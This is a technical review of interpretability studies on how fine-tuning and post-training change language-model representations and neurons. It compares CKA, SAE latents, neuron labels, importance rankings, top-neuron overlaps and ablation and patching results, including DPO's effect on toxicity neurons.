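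CKA also does not reliably track whether one network can use another's activations. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fed the activations of one image classifier through a linear map into the later layers of another. Some of these combined networks performed well despite different CKA scores.

### Scores for fine-tuned language models

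In the BERT era, most researchers concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2020 study by Merchant and colleagues that reached this conclusion. They also cite a 2021 study by Phang and colleagues, who used CKA on fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models and found one cluster of similar early layers and another of similar late layers. In 2020, John Wu and colleagues found that language models with different architectures could have similar layers overall even when their individual neurons differed. A rotation-invariant score such as CKA cannot rule out this pattern.

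Recent measurements still find large changes near the output. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers after full fine-tuning of four models, the largest of them Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, translation and question answering. But the result depends on both the test text and the training data. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on web text, while their later layers differed on instructions. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), the final-layer CKA between Llama-3-8B and its post-trained versions varied with the training corpus and the parts of speech the training targeted.

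*PRISM* (2026) examines mid-training and RL separately in three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Mid-training continued from the base model on about 27 billion tokens that included maths and code, and RL followed. The study averaged each text's residual-stream activations over its tokens and calculated CKA from 200 texts of each of three types. After RL, CKA with the mid-trained model stayed above 0.998 in every layer. Mid-training had a much larger and less regular effect. After it, CKA with the base model on maths prompts fell to about 0.63 in the last layer of Granite-3.3 and about 0.41 in a late layer of Nemotron-H.

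These low scores show that the small number of texts did not force CKA close to 1. The high scores after RL are also consistent with the small change in weights, since RL moved Granite-3.3's weights by only 0.03% of their length. But high CKA scores give little information about behaviour. RL raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on 200 maths problems from 43% to 65%, while its lowest CKA on maths prompts was 0.9996. The weight change is stronger evidence about neurons than CKA is. Mid-training moved Granite's feed-forward weights by 33%, so the distance limit that worked for short RL runs cannot rule out changes to the neurons after mid-training.

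SFT tends to change activations more than RL does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared RL and SFT versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had similar accuracy on a new task, with the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task. The RL version scored 0.94 and the SFT version 0.56 on a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models, so these scores aren't comparable with the CKA values in *PRISM*. RL and SFT used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so the learning rate is less likely to explain the whole gap than in some comparisons of weights.

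Few studies use a score that depends on the neuron basis. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) did so by comparing patterns of neuron activation in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 before and after fine-tuning for particular domains. It measured the difference with edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The distances were small in every layer, and the study concluded that the pretrained neurons remain largely reusable. Edit distance can miss some changes in position, since moving every neuron up by one index takes at most two edits. But a large-scale reshuffle or rotation should have produced much larger distances, so this result is better evidence about neurons than a high CKA.

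### Stable activations and changed latents in Gemma 3 1B

In May 2026, Chopra published a case in which two scores gave very different impressions of the same training. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Training used 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the other tasks.

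Chopra recorded the residual stream at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26, on 100 held-out examples per task (13 for tool calling), and compared it with the stream before training. Chopra also ran the same activations through a frozen SAE from Gemma Scope 2, trained on the starting model. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training, with the largest SAE (262,144 latents).

| Task | Raw activations, layers 7 / 13 / 22 | SAE latents, layers 7 / 13 / 22 |
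|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

Similarity scores for raw activations never fell below 0.96, while those for SAE latents fell to 0.557 at layer 22 after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead.) The gap appeared on every task and with all three SAE sizes. At layer 22, the latents moved further from their starting values at each checkpoint.

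A cosine of 0.96 is a larger change than it looks. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. Two features of the calculation can then widen the gap, though Chopra did not measure how much each contributes.

One is a large component that barely changes. Suppose training moves an activation from $(10,1,0)$ to $(10,0,1)$. The cosine is 0.99 because the first coordinate dominates, but the remaining parts are at right angles. The SAE's encoder subtracts a learned constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ before doing anything else:

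$$z=\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\tau}\big((h-b_{\mathrm{dec}})W_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

If $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is $(10,0,0)$, subtracting it leaves only the parts at right angles, and their cosine is 0. Real residual streams also contain a few coordinates with very large values.

Thresholding can also make a small change in latent values look like a complete change of content. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold $\tau$. Suppose two latents have thresholds of 1 and their values before thresholding change from $(1.05,0.95)$ to $(0.95,1.05)$. The cosine between these pairs is 0.995. After thresholding, they become $(1.05,0)$ and $(0,1.05)$, and the cosine is 0.

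To find out what had changed, Chopra extracted the main directions along which training had shifted the activations. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in the shift, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33%. Chopra then pushed the original activations along these directions and recorded which latents switched on or off. After training on MultiNLI, which involves no programming, four of the latents listed for layer 22 were related to code, but only ten were listed.

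The study also concludes that safety training disrupts early layers unusually strongly, based on a list of 30 switched latents for WildJailbreak at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. These totals are weak evidence because the method lists ten latents for each direction it flags as unusual, so they reflect only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By cosine similarity, WildJailbreak changed the layer 7 latents slightly less than MultiNLI or GSM8K did.

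The results also don't cover the step from a base model to a chat model, because the model Chopra calls "base" was Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned. Both columns of the table describe the residual stream. Individual neurons could have kept their weights and most of their responses while many small changes added up and moved the latents across their thresholds. Recording the feed-forward activations in the same runs and correlating each neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning would test this. Adding random shifts to the original activations, of the same size as those from fine-tuning, would show how much of the drop in latent similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

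## Neuron labels and importance rankings before and after post-training

A score for a whole layer doesn't show which of its neurons have changed. Several studies compare base and post-trained models neuron by neuron, and their figures for what stays the same range from under 15% to more than 99%. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study scores, how many neurons it selects and how much text it uses.

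### Labels read from the weights

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, labels neurons without running the model on any text. Each neuron gets the token whose output embedding $e_w$ best matches its input weights:

$$\mathrm{label}(i)=\arg\max_{w}\;e_w\cdot k_i$$

Labelling all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B this way takes less than ten seconds. Neuron 1,442 of layer 26, for example, gets the label "dog" and scores highly for "puppy" and for the word "dog" in other languages. Davies labelled the base and Instruct versions and found that 75.4% of neurons, including the dog neuron, had the same top token in both.

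The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so very little of this agreement can be due to chance. But the remaining 24.6% of neurons haven't necessarily changed meaning, because the comparison uses only each neuron's top-scoring token. If "dog" scores 5.00 and "puppy" scores 4.98, a shift of 0.03 in one score is enough to change the label.

We can estimate how many labels would change by chance. If a neuron's scores across the vocabulary follow a normal distribution, the best token leads the second-best by about 0.22 standard deviations on average. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B change by about 4.5% of their size from base to instruct. If this change points in a random direction, it moves each score by about 0.045 standard deviations and changes about 11% of the labels, even though the old and new weights have a cosine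 similarity of 0.999.

The real share of accidental flips is probably higher. The vocabulary often has separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and these can have nearly equal scores. Near-ties could explain much of the 24.6%, though Davies did not test this. Comparing each neuron's ten highest-scoring tokens before and after post-training would show how many labels changed to something unrelated.

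A preserved label is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it describes the input weights $k_i$ but not the value vector or the gate, which often points in a very different direction from $k_i$. The label doesn't give the sign of the neuron's effect either. For example, Davies's "California" neuron makes that word more likely when its activation is strongly negative.

### Importance rankings across training stages

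Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed neurons through pretraining and post-training. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE, one of the models in the study, has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons each in every layer and uses eight experts per token.

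The study scores a neuron by how much it adds to the residual stream over a body of text. If $p^e(t)$ is the weight that the router gives expert $e$ for token $t$, then neuron $i$ of that expert has the importance

$$I_i^e=\Big(\sum_t\big[p^e(t)\,m_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert v_i^e\rVert$$

where $m_i^e(t)$ is its activation and $v_i^e$ its value vector. For example, a neuron with activations of 4 and 3 on two tokens, a router weight of 0.5 for both and a value vector of length 2 has an importance of $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2}\times2=5$. If the router doesn't choose the expert, $p^e(t)$ is zero and the token adds nothing.

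Zhou and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a layer by this score, using 64 documents from each of eleven domains, such as mathematics, medicine and code. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings from successive checkpoints on the same text. The table gives the medians over domains and layers for two model families.

| Training step | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 0.972 | 0.853 |
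| SFT to DPO | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| DPO to final model | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Pretraining changed the rankings far more. The average correlation between OLMoE's rankings at 20 billion and about 5 trillion pretraining tokens was 0.337. For another model, OpenMoE, it was 0.450 between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. Labels or rankings from an early checkpoint would be a poor guide to the finished base model, let alone the chat model.

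The study concludes that post-training largely preserves neuron rankings, with median correlations of 0.997 in both families. But these medians pool all three post-training steps, two of which changed almost nothing. SFT had a clear effect, especially in Instella, where it changed the rankings more than either of the two training stages before the base release. The average correlation was 0.85 for SFT, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the earlier stages.

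A correlation of 0.85 also allows more movement than it suggests. Rearranging Spearman's formula gives the typical change in rank, as a root mean square:

$$d_{\mathrm{rms}}\approx n\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{6}}$$

An Instella layer has 90,112 neurons in its routed experts, so $r=0.853$ corresponds to a shift of about 14,000 places. In OLMoE, the shift is about 4,500 places out of 65,536 for SFT and about 1,200 for DPO.

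Some of this movement comes from the router. If SFT makes the router send more medical text to an expert, all of that expert's neurons become more important for medicine, even if their weights and responses stay the same. Zhou and colleagues separated changes in an expert's total importance from changes in how that total is divided among its neurons. For Instella's SFT step, changes in the division were larger in 247 of 286 combinations of domain and layer, though their median share was only 57%. A dense model has no experts whose totals could change, so the 0.85 may exaggerate how far SFT reorders neurons in such a model.

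Importance rankings can correlate highly even if neurons change what they respond to, because the score adds up a neuron's contributions over all the tokens of a domain. A neuron that used to respond to numbers in maths problems and now responds equally strongly to variable names would keep its importance. The rankings also come from raw text without a chat template, which marks where the user's turns and the model's turns begin and end. Rankings made from real chats might change more, as Gemma-2-9B's activations did on instructions in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*.

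### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues studied a much smaller group, the keystone neurons without which a model collapses. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any row or column of a weight matrix, including in attention layers. They gave each model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and recorded every neuron's average absolute activation while the model answered. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their matrix on all four prompts, then switched off a growing share of them until the model failed.

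Llama-3.1-8B has only 30 keystone neurons out of about 1.2 million, and its Instruct version has 90. Ji and colleagues report a high overlap between the keystone sets of base and instruct models in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3 mixture-of-experts families, and conclude that post-training mostly adds to a set established in pretraining. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) also found that a handful of neurons identified in instruct models are critical in their base versions.

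Gemma 3 is the exception, with much lower overlap between its base and instruct versions. Prompt choice is unlikely to be the reason. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five different groups of prompts, the neuron sets for each Gemma version overlapped by at least 86% on average. Post-training therefore seems to have replaced many of Gemma's keystone neurons, but it is unclear why this happened in Gemma and not in the other families.

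Sets of different sizes make any overlap figure hard to read. Ji and colleagues measured the overlap between prompt groups as intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Even if all 30 keystone neurons of Llama-3.1-8B are among the 90 of the Instruct version, $J$ is only 33%. The size difference is larger for Mixtral, which has 151 keystone neurons in the base model and 6,400 in the instruct model. At least 6,249 of the 6,400 must be new, which is hard to describe as adding to an existing set. However, Ji and colleagues tested only a few cut-offs per model, so some differences in size may come from the cut-offs.

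Keystone neurons are probably easy to find again after post-training because they rank so far above the others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their average activations are unusually high and vary unusually little from token to token. A small change in activation can't push such a neuron out of the top group. Few neurons have this margin, so we can't infer much about the rest from the stability of keystone neurons.

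### Top-200 lists for capital cities and grammar

The lowest figures come from *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, whose comparisons of base and instruct models include two simple tasks, recalling capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects. It uses a set of prompts with the property of interest, $\mathcal{P}^+$, and a set without it, $\mathcal{P}^-$. Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activations at the last token of the prompts:

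$$\delta_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^+|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}^+}m_i(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^-|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}^-}m_i(x)$$

The study lists the 200 neurons with the largest absolute differences in each model and counts how many appear on both lists.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 29 (14.5%) | 58 (29%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 24 (12%) |
| Expected by chance | 0.31 | 0.10 |

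The last row is a calculation that the study does not include. If two lists of $k$ neurons were independent random draws from $n$ neurons, each neuron on the first list would have a chance of $k/n$ of being on the second, so the expected overlap would be

$$k\times\frac{k}{n}=\frac{k^2}{n}$$

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, or 131,072 in total, so two random sets of 200 would share about $200^2/131{,}072\approx0.31$ neurons on average. The observed overlaps of 29 and 39 are about 95 and 128 times that. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 396,288 neurons, the corresponding overlaps are about 570 and 240 times chance.

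This comparison assumes that the neurons on both lists could come from anywhere in the model, whereas task neurons may cluster in a few layers. But even if all 200 neurons on each Llama list came from the same two layers, the overlap expected by chance would be only 2.4 neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) also compares overlaps with chance, reporting them as multiples of the chance level. It treats a Jaccard index of 0.12 between two sets of neurons as a strong link because random sets of those sizes would have an index of about 0.003.

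The two lists overlap more than chance would predict, so they are related, but most of the neurons on each list are missing from the other. The study presents this as evidence that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. Before accepting that, we need to know how much a neuron has to change to leave the list.

### How small changes empty a list of top neurons

Suppose that every neuron has one score in the base model, $X$, and one in the instruct model, $Y$. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is $\rho$. The share of the base model's top $k$ neurons that are also in the instruct model's top $k$ is then

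$$\Pr(Y>t\mid X>t),\qquad\text{where}\quad\Pr(X>t)=\frac{k}{n}$$

For the top 200 of 131,072 neurons, the threshold $t$ is 2.96. Numerical integration gives the following overlaps.

| Correlation between scores | Share of the top 200 in common |
|---|---|
| 0.998 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.97 | 69% |
| 0.85 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.15% |

With a correlation of 0.85, the two top-200 lists share only about a third of their neurons. For example, the neuron at rank 200 in the base model has a score of 2.96. Its expected score in the instruct model is $0.85\times2.96=2.52$, which is still higher than 99.4% of neurons but corresponds to a rank of about 770. Its actual score varies around 2.52 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so it has about a 20% chance of staying on the list. The highest-scoring neuron, at about 4.4, has a 93% chance, but most neurons on the list score close to the threshold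 because higher scores are rarer.

In this model, the overlaps of 12 to 29% correspond to correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. The upper end matches the rank correlation for Instella's SFT step. Studies that measure the same change will describe the neurons as fairly stable if they report the correlation of 0.85, but as mostly replaced by fine-tuning if they report the overlap of 36%.

Real scores won't follow this model exactly. If a few neurons score much further ahead than a normal distribution allows, as keystone neurons seem to, they are harder to displace from the top, so the same correlation leaves a larger overlap. Results from OLMoE hint at this. Zhou and colleagues ranked its neurons on two different samples of text, and the rankings correlated at about 0.84 in the cases they examined, all from pretraining. Normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.85 would share 45%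 of the top 1% of neurons, but in the finished OLMoE model, two samples from the same domain shared 68%. If the scores for capital cities and grammar have similar outliers, then their overlaps of 12 to 29% imply correlations below 0.65.

There are two other reasons to expect the contrastive lists to change more than the importance rankings. First, a difference between two averages is less stable than the averages themselves. If a neuron averages 3.0 on one set of prompts and 2.8 on the other, raising the first average by 5% barely changes the neuron's general activity but increases the difference from 0.2 to 0.35. Second, the contrastive scores use much less data. For capital cities and grammar, the contrastive study recorded one token from each of eight prompts with the property and eight without, so each score comes from 16 activations. The importance scores come from 64 documents per domain,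 each with up to 2,048 tokens.

The models differ too. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports a relative weight change of 11 to 16% for the Llama 3.2 series, compared with 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama-3.2-1B should therefore have more displaced neurons than the model Davies labelled, whichever method is used. A fair comparison would apply all the methods to the same pair of models, which nobody seems to have done.

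### Other studies that found large changes

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, also found that the set of selected neurons changed significantly, but its distribution across layers stayed much the same. They compared base and chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model on 1,200 instructions. For each instruction, they scored neurons by the share of tokens on which their activation was positive and selected those with the highest shares.

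This score produces many ties on short instructions. A 20-token instruction allows only 21 possible scores for hundreds of thousands of neurons. If a neuron's activation on one token drops from slightly above zero to slightly below, its score falls by 0.05, and the neuron leaves the set if the cut-off lies between the old and new scores. The score also ignores activation strength, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. Some of the reported turnover could therefore come from very small changes in activation.

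In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) describe neurons as relocating. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on tasks such as judging sentiment. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. They trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech from all the coordinates at once and ranked the coordinates by the probe's weights. After fine-tuning, more of the highest-ranked coordinates were in the lower layers of RoBERTa and XLNet, but not of BERT.

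This can happen without grammar neurons moving from one layer to another. Before fine-tuning, the information was highly redundant. A probe that used only the lowest-ranked 5% of coordinates identified parts of speech with 91 to 95% accuracy, almost as well as one that used the top 5%. When so many sets of coordinates work, small differences can determine which ones a probe ranks highest. Fine-tuning then removed some of this redundancy. In XLNet, the accuracy of the lowest-ranked 5% fell from 91% to 10% after training on a question-answering task, while the top 5% still reached 95%. In BERT, both accuracies hardly changed. The upper layers of XLNet had lost information that the lower layers still had, so the probe relied more on the lower layers.

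### The missing control

The contrastive study does not report how much top-200 lists from the same model overlap when only the prompts differ, a figure often called the noise ceiling. An overlap of 15 to 29% between base and instruct would be strong evidence of replacement if eight new pairs of prompts about capital cities produced a list that shared 90% of its neurons with the same model's first list, but weak evidence if the new list shared only 30%.

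Zhou and colleagues report the best available figures for this control. They split each domain's documents in half and compared the top neurons from the two halves within each of six mixture-of-experts models.

| Neurons selected per layer | Same domain, different documents | Different domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6.25% | 58 to 74% | 15 to 24% | 6.25% |
| Top 1% | 51 to 68% | 8 to 13% | 1% |

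Changing the documents replaced between a quarter and two-fifths of the top 6.25%, and up to half of the top 1%. The contrastive lists contain about 0.15% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.05% of those in Qwen2.5-3B, and they come from far less text, so changing the documents would probably leave even less overlap between lists from the same model. The ranges in the table also give context for the 12 to 29%. In these models, a top-1% list for medicine shares about as many neurons with a list for code or chat as some base lists share with their instruct versions.

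The ceiling depends heavily on the amount of text. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using 378 programming problems, then repeated the selection with fewer. The Jaccard index with the full selection was 0.82 with 100 problems and above 0.89 with 200 or more. These figures somewhat overstate the stability of the selection because the smaller samples were part of the full one, but they suggest that a few hundred examples can produce a fairly stable list.

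When both models receive the same prompts, the highest possible overlap is 100%, because an unchanged model would produce the same list twice. The noise ceiling, which comes from running one model on different prompts, does not limit this overlap, but it still shows how easily neurons enter and leave the list for reasons unrelated to training. By this standard, SFT had a small effect in OLMoE. The rank correlation before and after SFT was 0.97 on the same text, compared with 0.84 when the text changed and the checkpoint stayed fixed.

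*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull the model's answer towards it. It ranks connections between components rather than neurons. Base and instruct versions shared 64 to 66% of their top 5% of connections, while within a single model, the top connections for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore made barely more difference than the choice of anchor. Without the within-model comparison, the first figure would suggest that instruction tuning replaced about a third of the top connections.

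The same control would be easy to run for neurons. A researcher could write two independent sets of a few hundred prompts about capital cities, run both through the base and instruct models, and rank the neurons for each of the four combinations. The overlap between the two base lists measures the noise from the choice of prompts. The overlap between base and instruct on the same prompts reflects both the effect of training and the similarity that comes from using the same prompts. Comparing base on one set with instruct on the other removes that similarity. If this overlap is close to the overlap between the two base lists, post-training has changed the ranking little beyond the noise. Reporting the new ranks of neurons that drop off the list would also help, because a neuron that falls from rank 150 to rank 600 may still serve the same function, while one that falls to rank 60,000 probably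 doesn't.

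## Interventions: whether the same components still cause the same behaviour

A ranking shows which neurons are active during a task, but an active neuron does not necessarily affect the answer. Later layers may not use its output, or another neuron may cancel that output. The most direct test of whether a neuron has kept its effect is to change its activation in both the base and the post-trained model and compare how the outputs change.

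### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation switches a component off, either by setting its activation to zero or by fixing it at its average over many texts. The average is often safer, because a neuron's activation may rarely be zero, and later layers can fail just because they receive an unusual input. Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from a different run, either of the same model on another prompt or of another model on the same prompt. If copying a neuron's activation from the tuned model into the base model makes the base model behave like the tuned one, the change in that activation is enough to cause the difference in behaviour.

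A first-order approximation shows what an ablation depends on. Let $L$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a toxic word, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. Switching off neuron $i$ removes $m_i v_i$ from the stream, so the neuron's effect is about

$$\text{effect}_i(x)\approx m_i(x)\,\big(v_i\cdot g(x)\big)$$

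Earlier layers affect $m_i$, and later layers affect $g$. Suppose $m_i=2$ and $v_i\cdot g=0.5$, so the effect is 1. If a change in earlier layers halves the activation, the effect halves too. If later layers stop responding to the direction $v_i$, the effect disappears, even though the neuron fires as strongly as before.

If two neurons do the same job, ablating (switching off) either one alone may not change the model's behaviour, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

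### The 2024 account of DPO and toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used interventions to study how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and found the value vectors closest to it in direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them, the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19, from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored automatically on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO lowered it to 0.208.

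DPO did not remove these neurons. Every group of weights the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons fired less, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted away from their input weights. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to small changes in many earlier value vectors, most of which had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. These changes could still produce the shift because GPT-2's nonlinearity, GELU, gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, so a change in their value vectors contributes in the opposite direction. For example, if a value vector changes by $-d$ and its neuron's activation is $-0.1$, the change adds $+0.1d$ to the stream.

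The researchers checked whether the tuned model could still produce toxic text by multiplying the input weights of its seven most toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about the level before DPO. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons and leaves them in place, which would help explain why safety training is easy to undo.

### Patching the toxic neurons in four models

The experiment with seven neurons shows that toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when activated strongly enough, but not that DPO works mainly by reducing their activations. Yang and colleagues tested that claim by patching. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their post-DPO averages, then generated text from 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers. They computed the averages on the same prompts, over 20 generated tokens each.

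The study began with the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the toxicity probe. The percentages in the table are shares of the drop in toxicity that DPO itself achieved. The percentages for the four groups are calculated from the study's scores.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
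| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.455 (16.5%) |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 (121%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.138 (117%) |

The toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The figure is highest for GPT-2 Medium, the only model in the earlier study. It is even lower if a neuron counts as toxic only when a toxic word is among the ten tokens nearest its value vector. Llama-3.1-8B has seven such neurons, and patching them accounts for 2% of the drop.

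The four groups contain every neuron whose contribution along the probe direction $W$ fell during DPO. For neuron $i$, this fall is

$$\Delta_i=\big(m_i^{\text{pre}}v_i^{\text{pre}}-m_i^{\text{dpo}}v_i^{\text{dpo}}\big)\cdot\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$ by whether each neuron's value vector points with or against the probe, and by whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Neurons whose value vectors point against the probe, which they call anti-toxic, reduce toxicity when their activations rise. In the three larger models, about half of all neurons have a negative average activation.

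Patching all four groups reproduces most or all of DPO's effect, but part of this success comes from how the researchers chose the groups. Since the value vectors barely change, a toxic-aligned neuron can have a positive $\Delta_i$ only if its activation fell, and an anti-toxic one only if its activation rose. The way the groups are defined therefore guarantees this pattern. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and alignment with the probe was at most 0.004.

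Together, the four groups contain 52 to 58% of the feed-forward neurons in each model, and the remaining neurons moved in the opposite direction. When the researchers patched only those remaining neurons, toxicity rose in every model, including from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma. The four-group patch probably beat DPO in two models because it left these neurons out. DPO's result is the small difference between two large opposing totals, so patching every neuron at once would better test whether feed-forward activations account for it.

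A further experiment avoids most of this selection problem because it uses no information from the model after DPO. The researchers grouped neurons only by their alignment with the probe and their original sign. They then took the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe and moved each activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity fell to 0.241, the level DPO reached, and the other three models fell slightly below their DPO levels. Text quality also declined, with the overlap between Llama's text and real Wikipedia continuations falling from 0.225 to 0.196. Still, this is good evidence that tiny shifts spread over many neurons can change behaviour substantially.

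Using a single toxicity probe is a weaker point. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 Medium into three directions, roughly for swearing, insults and sexual language, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. How a neuron is grouped therefore depends on treating toxicity as a single direction.

A neuron label such as "promotes insults" can remain correct after DPO. The patched model keeps its original value vectors, and these old output weights produce most of the new behaviour with only slightly different activations. But a list of the neurons with that label would be a poor guide to how the model became less toxic.

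### Language neurons carried from Llama 2 base to chat

Few studies choose neurons in a base model and then test the same ones in its chat version. Le and Li (2026) did this in *CRANE* for neurons important to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in Llama 2 7B. They count each column of a feed-forward layer's projection matrices as a neuron, so their units may not correspond one to one with hidden units.

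Le and Li selected the neurons using relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model, dividing the output score among the components of each layer while keeping the total constant. Each neuron receives a share of the score for each text. They chose neurons whose shares had high kurtosis (a few dominant values) for one language and low kurtosis for the other two. They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero in the base model, and afterwards did the same to the same neurons in the chat model, without a new search. The table gives the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points, on a multiple-choice test in each language.

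| Neurons switched off | Model | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Base | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| English | Chat | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | Base | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | Chat | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | Base | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Vietnamese | Chat | 2.9 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

The Vietnamese neurons transferred best. Switching them off lowered the chat model's Vietnamese score from 40.7% to 28.7%, close to the 25% that guessing would give, and cost at most 3 points in the other languages. Le and Li summarise this selectivity in a score that combines two fractions. If $\Delta_t$ is the drop in the target language, $\Delta_o$ the largest drop in another language and $S_t$ the original score, the fractions are

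$$P=\frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t+\Delta_o},\qquad R=\frac{\Delta_t}{S_t}$$

and the summary score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. For Vietnamese in the chat model, $P=0.80$ and $R=0.30$, which gives 0.43, compared with 0.47 in the base model. The English neurons fell from 0.33 to 0.11, and the Chinese ones from 0.08 to 0.02.

The evidence for English and Chinese neurons is weak even before the transfer. The Vietnamese score fell most in five of the six rows, including both rows for Chinese neurons. In the base model, switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.1 points, twice as much as switching off the supposed Chinese neurons. Switching off random neurons hardly affected the Vietnamese score, so the selected sets do contain neurons that the Vietnamese score depends on. Le and Li report no random control for the chat model, where it would be most useful.

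The chat model also answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the scores for Vietnamese from 7.0 to 4.9 and barely changed those for English, from 8.0 to 7.9. But it also lowered the scores for Chinese from 6.8 to 5.5, and switching off the English neurons hurt Vietnamese answers more than English ones.

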